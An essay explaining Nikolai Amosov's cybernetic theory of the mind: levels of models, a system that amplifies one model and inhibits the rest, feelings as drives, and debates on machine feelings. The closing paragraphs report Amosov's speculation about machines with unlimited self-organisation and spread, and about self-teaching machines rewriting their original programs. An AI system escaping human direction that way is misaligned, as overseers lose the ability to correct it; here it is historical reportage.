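# Nikolai Amosov's model of the psyche and its system of reinforcement and inhibition

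## The mind as levels of models, 1964–1968

Nikolai Amosov (1913–2002) was a heart surgeon in Kyiv who also ran a research department in biocybernetics, the study of living things as systems that process information and regulate themselves. From 1964 he set out a theory of the mind in which the brain builds simplified models of the world, of its own actions and of the body. These models are arranged in levels, and each higher-level model sums up several from the level below. Many models are active at any moment, and a separate mechanism, the system of reinforcement and inhibition (SUT, from the Russian initials), strengthens the most active one and suppresses the rest. Amosov thought machines could work in the same way, and his department later built networks and robots to test the idea.

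Amosov trained as a mechanic, worked for three years at a power station in Arkhangelsk, and then took degrees in medicine (1939) and engineering (1940). As a student he read about theories of thinking and wanted to continue in physiology, but the only postgraduate place open was in surgery, according to the museum guide of the Amosov National Institute of Cardiovascular Surgery, *Меморіальний кабінет-музей академіка М.М. Амосова* (2024). He spent the war as leading surgeon of a field hospital. In 1952 he moved to Kyiv, where he became one of the first Soviet surgeons to operate with a heart-lung machine, which he and his colleagues built. He turned to cybernetics because he wanted to know why operations failed. His first attempt, diagnosing heart defects by punched card, produced little beyond a standardised case history. A physiology laboratory was more successful. Engineers and mathematicians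 joined it, and Amosov eventually headed a department at the Institute of Cybernetics, where he remained in charge until 1990. The museum guide dates his leadership from 1959, while a centenary tribute in the Ukrainian Neurosurgical Journal, *Академіку Миколі Михайловичу Амосову — 100 років* (2013), dates the department's founding to 1960.

A few years earlier, no Soviet institute could have opened such a department. In 1953 *Voprosy Filosofii*, the state's philosophy journal, ran an attack titled "Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?", and a 1954 philosophical dictionary defined the field as a reactionary pseudoscience. After Stalin's death, the same journal printed the first defences in 1955. Norbert Wiener's founding book, *Cybernetics*, came out in Russian in 1958, and in 1961 a Party congress declared the field one of the major tools for creating a communist society. By 1963 *Voprosy Filosofii*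 was publishing Amosov's work on information and programs in complex systems. But the department's own history, reproduced on the web page *1972-5 – TAIR Autonomous Robot*, describes the reaction to his 1965 book as "weakly aggressive" and suggests that his seat in the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, helped make his theories acceptable.

### The texts

The same history dates the hypothesis to 1964 and its main statement to the Russian book of 1965, which researchers in the department treated as a bible for a couple of decades. Amosov studied the whole brain of a person living in society, rather than memory, perception or learning separately. His work quickly became available in English. In May 1965 the Joint Publications Research Service, a US government translation office, issued *One approach to modeling psychological functions, USSR* (1965), by Amosov and others. Two years later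 Spartan Books of New York published Leo Finegold's translation of the Russian book as *Modeling of thinking and the mind* (1967).

The fullest statement from these years available online is a popular booklet, *Моделирование сложных систем* ("Modelling of Complex Systems"; Amosov, 1968), which covers everything from the cell to society in under ninety pages. The Kyiv publisher Naukova Dumka printed 20,000 copies, priced at 15 kopecks each. Amosov warns at the start that he has probably made mistakes because the subject is so wide and the text so short. He argues from diagrams and small worked examples, which show how a network could recognise things but are not evidence that a brain does it the same way.

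### Models, information and memory

Amosov defines a system as a number of elements linked so that they function as a whole. He calls a system complex when nobody can yet picture its exact structure, which in practice means living things and the societies they form. He defines a program as a sequence of changes over time that is built into the system's structure and triggered by particular outside influences. Examples include the order of a worker's movements and the passage of impulses along a reflex arc.

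A model is a system whose structure and function reflect those of another system, the original. It always simplifies the original and usually distorts it. Information is the knowledge a model expresses about a system. Claude Shannon's information theory uses the word differently, for a quantity measured in bits that does not depend on meaning.

Many things count as models under this definition. A drawing reflects an object's structure through its own structure. Excited cells in the retina also reflect structure, but through their activity, so the pattern vanishes when the activity stops. An electrocardiogram on paper records the heart's activity as a structure, while the same trace on an oscilloscope screen reflects that activity through activity on the screen.

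Amosov brings in information because he thinks physics and chemistry alone cannot explain what complex systems do. His example is a person who obeys a spoken command, even one that leads to his own destruction. The muscles move because of the pattern of the vibrations in the air, not their energy. He infers that one could in principle keep a program and replace the physical processes that carry it out, so an artificial system might move, grow and adapt by the same programs as a living one. The example shows that a signal's pattern can matter more than its energy, but not that any material could carry out the same program.

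In the booklet, "memory" means both the ability to retain models and the retained models themselves. Short-term memory is heightened activity in a group of elements, like the excitation of the retina or the glow of a television screen, and it fades soon after the stimulus ends. Long-term memory lies in the structure of the elements or in the links between them. Amosov's examples are the neurons of the brain and the stored program of a computer.

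### Recognition by levels

Recognition uses both kinds of memory. A device receives a signal, holds it briefly as a temporary model, compares it with a standard in permanent memory and, if the two match, sends out its own signal, which is a new and more general model. Even a single receptor works this way. Amosov's example is a light-sensitive ending at the back of the eye that produces one nerve impulse for every ten quanta of light that fall on it. The next level takes these impulses as its input and repeats the process. Amosov calls a level an *etazh*, meaning a storey of a building.

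His first example concerns patterns in space. On the first level lies a row of receptors, *a* to *h*, each either active (1) or at rest (0). He calls them a primary alphabet. The second level has its own letters, *A* to *H*, each with links to particular receptors, and the third has letters more general still. Suppose that something in the outside world excites receptors *a*, *b*, *d* and *f*. The excitation passes along the links and activates *A*, which answers to *a* and *b*, and *B*, which answers to the other two. *A* and *B* together activate a single model on the third level, α. With ∧ for "and", the wiring amounts to this:

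A = a ∧ b  
B = d ∧ f  
α = A ∧ B

One active element now represents the whole picture. The network's links are its permanent memory and also do the comparing, so no separate lookup is needed. A computer could reach the same result by searching stored tables that convert one alphabet into the next.

The second example concerns sequences and uses one receptor, again with the states 1 and 0, and a clock. The receptor holds each letter for one tick. Each model on the second level collects three letters in a row, compares them with its standard and, if they match, becomes active for three ticks, which gives the next three letters time to arrive. Each model on the third level responds when two second-level models become active in a given order. If the receptor passes through 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, one second-level model matches 101, another matches 110, and a third-level model *x*, which stands for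 the "word" 101 110, becomes active.

In this example, three binary letters allow eight words, and ordered pairs of those words allow sixty-four. This supports Amosov's general point that higher levels have room for more models as well as broader ones. He adds that people combine both methods by recognising spatial patterns on each level and then joining them into words, so that a changing scene becomes a sequence of images.

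### What the higher levels lose

Both networks are rigid, since only an exact pattern triggers each response. Amosov states that living systems differ because their receptors respond by degrees, the stimulus keeps changing, and the comparison with the standard is probabilistic. One higher-level model therefore responds to a whole set of similar patterns on the level below. He lets the rigidity of the match vary from 0 to 1 but gives no formula for it, so anyone building the network would have to decide how similar two patterns must be to count as a match.

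Approximate matching loses information. If five similar combinations on the second level all excite the same letter on the third, nobody can tell from the active letter which of the five excited it. More information is lost with each further level and each loosening of the match, so nobody can rebuild the original picture from the model at the top.

Models of quality partly make up for this. They register how strong a stimulus was and how fast it changed, and they become active alongside the models of meaning. Amosov gives the example of speech, where intonation, tempo and loudness can change how a listener interprets a sentence. A simple network can do something similar if its builder replaces receptor *a* with several receptors, *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃, which switch on at different stimulus strengths.

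Amosov accepts the remaining loss of detail because a memory that kept everything would have to be unimaginably large, and because brief models make it easier to find what one needs. He calls approximate recognition by levels the only possible way to know complex systems, but his argument supports only the weaker claim that the method saves memory and makes searching easier. He also says that the fullest knowledge comes from keeping models of both lower and higher levels, which preserves the first picture together with its various meanings.

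A second source of distortion is that the standards in permanent memory change with time and with the state of the system. Different standards can produce quite different higher models from the same input. Amosov treats this as the origin of subjectivity in people and in any other system that makes models.

### Repetition, prediction and action

Amosov holds that in animals without a cerebral cortex, all the standards are inborn and exercise only improves them. The cortex can make new standards because the links between its cells become easier to pass with use and weaken when unused.

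The cortex is too small to store every possible scene, so it has to record an unfamiliar one piece by piece. Amosov illustrates this with a nonsense string, *raponikuvysilyude*, for which the brain has no model. As the eye moves along the string, the brain recognizes the familiar blocks *rapo*, *niku*, *vysi* and *lyude*. If the models of these blocks are A, D, R and G, the scene becomes the word ADRG. Temporary links hold the word together until it fades and its letters separate. While it lasts, an animal can work out what to do by adding up its responses to the parts, as in Amosov's example of a wolf, a sheep and a river.

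If the same scene keeps recurring, a new model, *A*, forms on a higher level and represents the entire sequence. The links from *a* to *b* to *c* become firm, as do the links between these three and *A*. The former word is now a single letter of a higher alphabet and can form part of longer words.

These links also make prediction possible without any additional mechanism. Once repetition has made them firm, the excitation of *a* spreads to *b* and *c*, and so to *A*, before the events that *b* and *c* represent have happened. The animal recognizes the word from its first letters and can act early, for instance to forestall an opponent. More levels allow longer words, which let the animal predict further ahead. The prediction is only probable, and the models of *b* and *c* become active whether or not the events follow, so the animal must later check the prediction against signals from its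 receptors.

In Amosov's model, action runs through the levels in the opposite direction from recognition. Excitation starts in a model of the whole act and spreads down to the muscles. It may branch, so that several muscles contract together, or reach them one after another. In one of his diagrams, three upper models activate the same three lower ones in different orders, producing three different movements. The levels correspond only loosely here too, because a given act can have several variants on the level below. When a motor model starts up, it also activates the sequence of signals that the muscles should send back. The brain compares the expected sequence with the actual one to check whether the movement is going correctly.

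In Amosov's account, humans have words as a further set of models besides the images of things. Words begin as labels for images, but with training they become independent of them and can call up images that nothing in a person's experience has confirmed, such as hell. Such an image may affect behaviour as strongly as something the person has seen, or more so. Amosov explains invention by the cortex's ability to join existing models into new combinations.

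### Three parts of a complex system

Amosov's general scheme of a complex system has three parts. The first, which he labels "cognition", contains models of the outer world and processes what happens there. The second contains models of action, through which the system affects its surroundings. The third is the inner sphere, the body with its own organs of control, and its models are the feelings. Amosov needs this part to explain why the system does anything at all, which recognition and movement alone do not explain. It holds the system's own programs, such as those for staying alive and reproducing. Each part has its own programs, and the life of the whole depends on how they interact. For example, feelings respond both to the state of the body and to models of the outer world, and they in turn influence what an animal recognises and does.

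Amosov claims that every complex system has these three parts, including the state, where soldiers and diplomats serve as receptors and effectors. Because the scheme fits a microbe as well as a government, it rules out very little. Its value is as a plan for building a model of a mind, since anyone who follows it must provide for needs as well as perception and movement.

The plan has no way to select among the many models that one input excites, which Amosov shows with another nonsense string, *ablumgonuviro*. On the second level it excites models for *ab*, *lumgo*, *nu* and so on. On the third it excites *ablumgo* and *nuviro*, and on the fourth a model of the entire string. At least six models, of the parts and of the whole, are then active at once. Approximate matching adds models that nearly match, the models of quality add more, and a changing scene also excites models of sequences.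 Amosov admits that the result looks at first like a chaos of models. To act purposefully, an animal has to single out one of these sets and suppress the others. Links that only pass excitation from level to level cannot do this, so Amosov concludes that a special system is needed.

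## How the system of reinforcement and inhibition selects a thought

In the 1968 booklet, Amosov supposes that the system of reinforcement and inhibition (SUT) has a central station and a network branching out from it. He does not place the station in any particular part of the brain.

"Reinforcement" is an awkward translation of the Russian *usilenie*, the word engineers use for amplifying a signal. Psychologists and computer scientists who work on reinforcement learning use the English term for a reward that follows an action and makes the learner more likely to repeat it. The Russian word for that is *podkreplenie*. SUT immediately raises the activity of a model that is already active, without giving a reward.

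Signals from the receptors excite many models on several levels, and feelings further excite some of them. Amosov thinks SUT probably amplifies whichever model is most excited at that moment, whether because of a strong outside stimulus or a feeling. The amplified model directs what the animal does. SUT inhibits the others, but they stay active at a low level and keep collecting information. When one of them becomes more excited than the amplified model, SUT amplifies it instead. In this account, thinking is a series of such switches, from a concrete image to a general model, a quality, a memory or a guess about the future. Amosov believes this is why verbal descriptions move in jumps and leave gaps.

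Feelings excite particular models and also supply the system of reinforcement and inhibition (SUT) with what Amosov calls "nervous energy". He may mean that a frightened animal amplifies its leading model more strongly and so narrows its attention, but he does not develop the idea.

### Selection without a central station

Animals without a cortex also have many models at once, but Amosov gives them no SUT. Instead, strong models, which a stimulus excites easily, inhibit weaker ones, so only one model stays active, or several that do not contradict each other. Past use and feelings both make a model strong. The animal therefore sees everything but recognises mainly what worries or interests it. Movement is controlled in a similar way. Once one variant of an act has started, an inhibitory system blocks switching to any other until the program finishes. Cells that receive feedback from the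 muscles then signal to the level above that the act is complete.

Amosov introduces SUT only for animals with a cortex. He attributes the need for it to their large number of models. This explains why these animals need dominance, which simpler animals already have, but not why they need a central station. A better reason, which Amosov does not use, is that a central station requires fewer connections. If each of a thousand models inhibited every other one directly, the brain would need 999,000 inhibitory links. A central station could work with 2,000, one from each model and one back.

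A network can select a winner without a separate organ to do it. *Concept of E-machine* describes a three-layer network in which the neurons of the middle layer inhibit each other until only one remains active. If several tie for the strongest input, random noise decides between them. Eliashberg studied this network in 1967, a year before the booklet came out. Mutual inhibition can also work together with a central source of inhibition. *What Is Working Memory and Mental Imagery?* describes a network in which every neuron of the middle layer inhibits every other, which can produce a single winner, and one auxiliary neuron inhibits the whole layer. Amosov has a good argument that a brain full of models must select among them, but his argument that a separate organ does the selecting is much weaker.

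### A worked example

The scene of the wolf, the sheep and the river can also illustrate selection. Amosov's booklet gives no numbers for the scene and no formula for SUT, so the numbers and the rule below are invented. Each model's total excitation is the sum of what it receives from outside and from feelings. SUT then adds 0.2 to the model with the highest total and subtracts 0.3 from each of the others, but never below zero.

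| Moment | Model | From outside | From feelings | Total | After SUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf present | Wolf | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| | Sheep | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| | River | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Wolf gone | Wolf | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| | Sheep | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| | River | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The river is the strongest outside stimulus, but fear raises the wolf's total above the river's. SUT then widens the gap from 0.2 to 0.7, making the wolf the clear focus of the animal's attention. When the wolf leaves, a little fear remains, but the river now has the highest total, so SUT amplifies it.

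When the wolf is present, SUT lowers the activity of the sheep and river models by only 0.3, so they stay active enough for the animal to register changes in the sheep and the river. If SUT subtracted 0.6, both models would fall to zero and the animal would notice only the wolf. With no inhibition, the river model would stay at 0.6 and keep competing with the wolf model for control of the muscles.

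The result also depends on timing, and the table assumes that SUT compares the totals afresh at each moment, before making its own correction. If the old correction were still in force when the wolf left, the wolf's model would stand at 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 and the river's at 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. They would tie, and with slightly more leftover fear the animal would keep attending to a wolf that was no longer there. Amosov's verbal description fits both versions, but the animal is easily distracted in the first and slow to shift its attention in the second.

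### Attention and the subconscious

Amosov calls this selection "attention" and considers it the first stage of consciousness, one that animals with a cortex already have. In today's language models, the word means giving a weight to each of many pieces of text and blending them, without selecting just one and without bodily needs biasing the result.

People need a more developed SUT than animals because they have many more cortical models to keep in order. According to Amosov, a person's SUT separates the strong systems of models, which carry out the current activity, from the weak ones. He explains the subconscious as the work of these weak systems, which gather information about secondary events inside and outside the body in case it becomes important. He insists that the subconscious is a way of processing information on inhibited models, not an anatomical region. The same model can therefore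 be conscious at one moment and subconscious at the next.

Inhibited models also process information as well as store it. Amosov holds that a person analyses a situation through several parallel channels and that some of this analysis can run automatically, outside awareness. Conscious and subconscious processing would then differ mainly in how strongly SUT amplifies the models involved. If speech draws on the amplified models, this would explain why a person can report one thought and not another. It would not explain why experience accompanies amplification, a question Amosov does not take up in the booklet. He calls consciousness a program, meaning a special way of processing information that makes a human being a member of society.

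SUT acts at once, but repeated selection could have lasting effects. Use strengthens the links between cortical cells, and Amosov adds that it also makes cells in the newer parts of the human cortex much more active afterwards. A model that often wins should therefore become easier to excite and win more often. Amosov uses this self-strengthening to explain how a seemingly trivial push can send two similar people in different directions, once each has become absorbed in something. He also warns that if feedback from the world is too weak to correct the favoured models, they can distort a person's whole picture of the present and the future, causing mental illness.

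### Imagination, time and other people

After attention, Amosov lists other programs of consciousness, starting with imagination. Animals already make simple predictions, but people have learned to disconnect real stimuli and actions and try things out on their models first. This is hard to reconcile with a system that amplifies whatever is most excited. Someone planning next week's work in a noisy room stays focused on a faint, internally produced model despite loud signals from the ears. Feelings could supply the missing excitation, and Amosov says that training enables the human cortex to suppress the older parts of the brain beneath it, but he does not explain how SUT selects the model over the stronger signal.

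Orientation in time is the ability to distinguish models of what is happening now from memories and from suppositions about the future. Amosov's account of prediction needs something like this, because without it an animal that expected a wolf would be in the same state as one that saw a wolf. Amosov names this program but does not describe what would mark a model as a memory or a supposition.

The programs of "I" and "not-I" provide models of other people, both individuals, usually close ones, and society in the abstract. These include models of other people's feelings, which affect a person's own feelings and therefore what that person chooses to do. Amosov thinks collective action required such models because people who work or fight together have to anticipate each other's actions. At higher levels of consciousness, a person uses more of these channels to analyse a situation. Amosov extends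 the idea to whole societies, whose "consciousness" he identifies with science in the widest sense, including the psychology and sociology a society uses to model its own members and structure.

### Evidence and Ukhtomsky's dominant

Amosov cites no experiment in support of SUT. He thought the many facts and theories in physiology and psychology were qualitative and often contradictory, and he complained that biologists ran their experiments too loosely to yield the numbers a model needs. He proposed that specialists build a model anyway from their best guesses, compare its behaviour with that of the original, and correct it step by step. He called such a model a modern kind of hypothesis. Amosov, Kasatkin and colleagues later developed his ideas in *Intelligent Behaviour Systems Based on Semantic Networks* (1973) as networks for planning, decision making and the evaluation of situations.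 A working network of this kind can show that a selection mechanism is workable, but finding out whether brains use it requires measurements on brains.

Physiologists were poorly placed to object. The department's history in *1972-5* describes them as tired after a long public argument over the theories of Ivan Pavlov, who had explained behaviour through conditioned reflexes. The traditional side had lost much of that argument by the time Amosov's book appeared in 1965.

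Soviet physiology also had an older theory of selection, the "dominant" of Alexei Ukhtomsky, whom Amosov does not mention in the booklet. Simonov (1992), in *Ukhtomskii and the Nature of the Human Ego*, describes a dominant as a reflex system that temporarily prevails over others and determines how the organism reacts to its surroundings. It is unusually excitable and stable, adds up stimuli, and continues after the stimulus that started it has gone. Outside the laboratory, dominants are the most pressing needs at the time. Ukhtomsky and Amosov agree that needs shape what an animal perceives and that one activity prevails over the rest.

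Unlike SUT, a dominant needs no central system, since a focus can develop in very different parts of the nervous system. Researchers can produce one by applying direct current through an electrode, and a tumour or an injury can have the same effect. The lack of a central system makes the dominant similar to the direct competition that Amosov describes in animals without a cortex. A dominant is also more persistent than the model SUT selects, which holds its place only while it is the most excited. An animal with a dominant might well keep attending to the wolf even when it is absent.

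In experiments that Simonov reports, hunger raised the activity of rats by only 10 per cent when there were no outside stimuli, but by 400 per cent under ordinary conditions. This supports the idea in Amosov's scheme that needs and outside stimuli act together. It fits less well with the simple addition in the wolf example, where a feeling contributes the same amount whatever is happening outside. Hunger seems instead to make the animal more responsive to everything around it, although a rat's general activity is only a rough measure of the excitation of a model in its brain.

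Similarly, hungry people become more sensitive to the smell of food and to other smells. A dominant therefore starts out broad, and the animal learns only later which signals matter. When a signal is followed by the end of a dominant state, an animal can form a conditioned reflex after one or two pairings, whereas in Amosov's model firm links form through many repetitions. None of these results is evidence for a central station.

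Researchers still use the concept of the dominant. In *Потенциальное решение «трудной проблемы» сознания* ("A Potential Solution to the 'Hard Problem' of Consciousness"), Igumen Feofan (V. I. Kryukov) (2020) combines it with O. S. Vinogradova's theory of attention and a model of his own. He argues that the combination can solve four of six open problems about consciousness.

### Can there be only one winner?

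People walk while they talk, and they often need several ideas at once. Even the animal in the wolf example needs both "wolf" and "river" to escape by swimming across. A system that amplified "wolf" and suppressed "river" would make that combination harder to find.

Amosov has some answers to this. The amplification could move quickly between the models while short-term memory holds the scene together. A higher-level model could represent the whole situation and win as a single unit, though only if the animal had met that situation often enough to form one. Inhibited models could also handle part of the task, as they presumably do when someone walks without thinking about it. And when Amosov turns to people, he writes of strong *systems* of models, where earlier he wrote of one model. This last change answers the objection but weakens the theory, because if the winner can be a group of any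 size, "one winner" means little more than that the models active together must not interfere with each other, which he had already said of animals without a cortex.

A designer can also allow several winners from the start. *A cognitive neural architecture able to learn and communicate through natural language* (2015) describes ANNABELL, a system built entirely from artificial neurons. In its learning subnetworks, a fixed number of neurons, *k*, win each competition, and only connections leading to the winners change. Setting *k* to one would give a single winner, as in SUT. A larger *k* lets several neurons represent a situation together while inhibition suppresses the others. ANNABELL thus shows that a network can limit activity without reducing it to a single element. However, its neurons are much simpler than Amosov's models, each of which may stand for a whole object or situation, so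 the comparison does not settle how many thoughts a brain can amplify at once.

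## Feelings and drives, and the case for building them into machines

In the wolf example, fear settled the contest. Amosov therefore has to explain where feelings come from and how they lead to action.

### What feelings do

A feeling's excitation at a given moment reflects what the animal needs, which depends on the state of its body, its situation and its inborn programs. Amosov sorts these programs by whether they serve the animal itself, its family line or its species. They often conflict, and different ones prevail at different times of life. The programs look purposeful only because species with worse ones died out.

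Some feelings, such as hunger, start "from below", in the body. Others, such as fear and anger, start "from above", when a model of something outside excites them. They range from a faint sensation to a full emotion. The programs behind complex drives such as reproduction are long chains of reflexes that run through the nerves and especially through hormones.

Curiosity is a drive that does not depend on a bodily need. When the senses produce a model that matches no standard in permanent memory, the animal begins a search. It turns its receptors towards the object and then acts on it to get more information, though it may have no conscious goal. Amosov treats curiosity as an inborn reflex that upbringing strengthens in people. It is probably the easiest of his drives to build into a machine, because a failed match triggers it without input from a stomach or glands.

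The "nervous energy" that feelings supply to SUT is a weak idea if taken literally. In *Психические явления и мозг* ("Mental Phenomena and the Brain"), the philosopher David Dubrovsky (1971) argued that even if thoughts had a special energy, it would not explain why one thought differs from another. He cited Robert Hinde, who had concluded that energy theories of motivation were useless for connecting motivation to physiology. Dubrovsky was criticizing other Soviet writers, not Amosov. His criticism does not apply if "nervous energy" means only that feelings add excitation, which is all the rest of Amosov's model requires.

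Feelings influence action as well as attention. The model of one object is usually linked to several models of action, and feelings make one of these easier to excite than the others. For example, an animal that meets a rival is more likely to attack if it is angry and to flee if it is afraid. The feelings stay active until the act is finished, so they provide feedback on it, along with signals from the muscles. A person also watches the effect on the object. If the results do not match the plan, the person tries harder, changes the plan or gives up.

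### How instilled feelings override inborn ones

People can act against their strongest bodily needs. Amosov explains this with a diagram in which the model of an outside event is linked to two actions. An inborn feeling supports the first. The second has no biological use, but society needs it, and long training strengthens the links that lead to it. Eventually the event also excites an instilled feeling, such as duty or conscience, while the inborn feeling is suppressed. In an invented example, a hungry guard at a food store sees bread and keeps guarding it instead of eating it.

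Training can do this because the links between cells in the newer parts of the human cortex strengthen easily. Amosov thinks that society could not have formed otherwise, and he compares its formation to the origin of many-celled organisms. The body keeps cells from multiplying freely for the good of the whole, and society restrains its members in a similar way. He adds that instilled feelings can affect bodily processes and even turn them against their biological purpose. He gives no example, but a hunger strike would be one.

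The inborn feelings do not disappear. A person's behavior depends on how much biological and economic conditions strain the instincts, and on how well upbringing has trained the person's ethics. The guard might therefore hold out for a day but give in after a week, even though the guard's sense of duty has stayed the same. Since unused links weaken, instilled feelings should fade in someone who never has to act on them.

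The weakness of this account is that Amosov offers no way to measure either kind of feeling in advance. Whether or not the guard eats the bread, we can explain his choice afterward by saying that hunger or duty was stronger. The account can't predict what he will do unless someone can estimate the strength of both feelings before he acts.

### Choosing an action in imagination

Amosov describes a longer procedure for deliberate choices. When a person recognises a situation, it excites several feelings at once, some belonging to different instincts and others to instilled programs such as duty. Each feeling may suggest a different action. The person imagines carrying out these actions one after another, and each imagined result excites two centres in the brain, one for the pleasant and one for the unpleasant. The person remembers how pleasant and unpleasant each result was.

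The person then repeats the exercise from other people's points of view, using the "not-I" models. Their imagined feelings combine with the person's own and excite the same two centres. The person compares all the variants and then carries out the best one. The same channels correct the action as it happens.

Amosov gives no numbers, so the ones below are invented. Each score is the pleasant minus the unpleasant.

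| Action | Score for me | Score for the other person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | −4 | +1 |
| 2 | +3 | +1 | +4 |

If I consider only myself, I choose action 1. If the other person's feelings count as much as mine, I choose action 2.

Most people give some weight to others, but less than to themselves. Let *w* be the weight of the other person's feelings, from 0 (none) to 1 (equal to mine). Action 2 wins when

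3 + *w* > 5 − 4*w*, that is, when *w* > 0.4.

The same person could therefore choose action 2 when a friend would suffer and action 1 when a stranger would. The choice also depends on how accurately I model the other person. If I wrongly imagine that action 1 will give my friend +1 instead of −4, its total rises to +6 and I choose it, even though I care about my friend just as much.

An instilled feeling can change the result without any sympathy. Suppose action 1 means breaking a promise, and my sense of duty lowers my own score for it by 3 points, from +5 to +2. Action 2 then wins even when *w* is zero.

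Amosov's rule for the final comparison is incomplete. He says that the best action excites the pleasant centre most and the unpleasant centre least, but one action may do the first and another the second. Action 1's +5 might be 9 points of pleasure minus 4 of displeasure, while action 2 brings 3 points of pleasure and no displeasure. Subtracting displeasure from pleasure, as in the table, decides between them, but a cautious person might count displeasure double. Action 1 would then score only +1 for me, and action 2 would again score higher.

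The scheme also leaves out probability, although Amosov holds that all prediction is uncertain. An unlikely pleasant result counts as much as a certain one, unless the person imagines the unlikely one less vividly.

### The argument for machine feelings

Amosov describes feelings almost entirely by what they do, which suggests that an engineer could build them. He does not set out the argument step by step in 1968, but most of it is there:

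1. It is possible to keep the program of a complex system and replace the physical processes that carry it out.
2. What makes a model a feeling is its function. It reflects a need, adds excitation to other models and biases the choice of action.
3. A machine with models that performed these functions would therefore have feelings.

Amosov states the first premise, and his account of feelings suggests the second. He does not draw the conclusion, and his list of programs that an artificial system could share with living things does not include feelings.

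Dubrovsky accepted something close to the first premise. He held that different signals can carry the same information, and that the same model can in principle be built from different materials if they allow the necessary organisation. This condition matters for feelings because of hormones, which act slowly and reach many organs at once. A machine would need a substitute that did the same, and a slowly changing number read by every part of its program might be enough.

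The second premise is harder to defend. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov made a similar argument about life and thought in a talk collected in *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected* (Berq, Kol'man and Pekelis, 1968). He said that if "alive" and "thinking" have purely functional definitions, then artificial living and thinking beings are possible in principle. He also asked whether machines could feel glad or sad, or want something, and thought it unintelligent to avoid such questions by defining machines as incapable of these things. But his argument, like Amosov's, depends on accepting a functional definition, so someone who rejects that definition need not accept the conclusion.

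The usual reason for rejecting it is that a machine might reproduce everything a feeling does without experiencing anything. An engineer could label a number in a program "fear", make it rise when danger approaches and have it trigger an escape, and the program might still not feel afraid. *Falling in Love*, a draft chapter by the American AI researcher Marvin Minsky, opens with a citizen who insists that nothing mechanical could have genuine feelings such as love.

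The editors of the Soviet collection, Berq and colleagues, also disagreed with Kolmogorov. They wrote in their foreword that ascribing consciousness to machines resembled denying that consciousness exists. They regarded consciousness as a function of the human brain and a product of social labour as well as evolution. If scientists one day grew artificial organisms with a mental life, the editors saw little reason to call them machines. This last point concerns only the choice of word, and Kolmogorov had already objected to settling the question on that basis.

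A functionalist can reply that the objector has to say what the machine lacks. We don't observe another person's fear directly, but infer it from what sets it off, how it directs attention and what the person then does. If a machine matched a frightened person in all these respects, the objector would need some other reason to deny that it was afraid, and the first premise rules out using its material alone as that reason.

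This reply challenges the objection but does not prove the second premise. Other people's brains and bodies resemble our own, which gives us another reason to believe that they feel. Each of us also knows from our own case that feelings are experienced. Amosov's definition leaves this out, so a machine could satisfy it and we would still not know whether the machine experiences anything.

Dubrovsky's own theory gives experience a possible function. He suggested that a person has information in a "pure" form, without being aware of the nerve signals that carry it. Someone who sees a tree experiences the tree and not the impulses from the retina. He thought this ability might have arisen because control requires the information, whatever form the signal takes. If so, a machine that controlled itself in the same way might need experience too.

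But Dubrovsky denied that the computers of his day had reached this stage. In his view, only a self-organising system processes information in the full sense, because only such a system uses it for its own goals, whereas a computer's goals ultimately belong to people. He did think an artificial self-organising system was possible. He does not mention Amosov in this discussion, although his bibliography lists three of Amosov's works. His objection applies to Amosov's theory because, in that theory, feelings reflect needs. A computer without needs would have nothing for feelings to reflect, so its builders would first have to give it something like a body to maintain.

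Fifty years later Dubrovsky still accepted functionalism but wanted it to take account of consciousness. *Задача создания Общего искусственного интеллекта и проблема сознания* ("The Task of Creating Artificial General Intelligence and the Problem of Consciousness"; Dubrovsky, 2021) discusses a Russian book on general AI. According to the book, such a system would have counterparts of curiosity and surprise, but even social robots can only simulate feelings. Dubrovsky agrees that engineers could in theory reproduce some functions of consciousness without subjective experience. They would first need an exact description of what each conscious state does, and he finds the book's descriptions too abstract for that. Amosov's account of feelings has the same problem, since he names their functions but rarely specifies them closely enough to program.

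### What Amosov expected of machines

In 1968 Amosov expected the first artificial intellect to copy the brain's "semantic" program for processing information and leave out the "emotional" one. It would learn to turn words into images and abstract concepts, and it could take over much of the work of processing the rapidly growing scientific literature. It would not be a full model of a personality, because it would lack will and creativity.

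His theory suggests why he linked these with emotion. According to Amosov, a system that controls something needs a goal, and the goal needs enough "energy" to keep the system going when the object resists. That energy comes from inborn programs, upbringing or goals the system has created for itself. He describes training the will as training one's models of ideals and of control. A purely semantic machine could analyse a problem but would not care about the answer. Amosov says nobody can predict some discoveries, such as a means of controlling emotions that would allow an artificial intellect to match people's creative energy.

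He soon became more confident. His book *Artificial Mind* came out in Kyiv in 1969. In *Modeling of intelligence*, Amosov (1974) predicted that models with the same algorithmic structure as human intelligence would appear in the fairly near future and eventually surpass it. In his theory, that structure includes feelings, unless "intelligence" here means only the semantic program. *Algorithm of intellect and its evolution* (Amosov, 1979) cited both *Artificial Mind* and the 1965 book. He remained interested in the subject to the end of his life. *Энциклопедия Амосова* (2002) ("Amosov's Encyclopedia"), which republished his popular works with later notes, listed "mechanisms of Reason and Artificial Intelligence" among five lines of research that had grown out of ideas he first had as a young man in Cherepovets.

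The booklet of 1968 already contains a bolder possibility. In a table that classifies complex systems, Amosov places machines after cells, organisms and societies.

| Class | Structure | Code | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | Rigid, made of molecules | Chemical | Variation through mutation |
| Organism with a cortex | Rigid, made of cells | Chemical, nerve impulses and movements | Limited self-organisation through learning |
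| Human society | Flexible, made of people, models and things | Models and things | Extensive self-organisation through creativity |
| Hypothetical system of machines | Flexible and without limits, made of artificial elements | Various | Unlimited self-organisation and spread |

Amosov says the fourth class may never exist. He doesn't argue separately for the word "unlimited", which seems to continue the trend of the first three rows. Such machines would still need materials and energy, and their models would still simplify and distort. The table also shows that this class is far from the semantic machine, which would help people with their reading. Amosov notes that computers currently carry out people's will, but he expects them to acquire their own links with nature, technology and people.

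Amosov saw a danger in machines that learn. People's thinking is limited and subjective, and people also get carried away by the models they favour. Machines would be limited and subjective too, because these faults arise whenever a system extracts information. He hoped at first that machines would not get carried away, but then doubted it, because a complex model has to teach itself and changes its original programs in doing so. He answered only that self-learning can be regulated, without saying who would regulate it or how.

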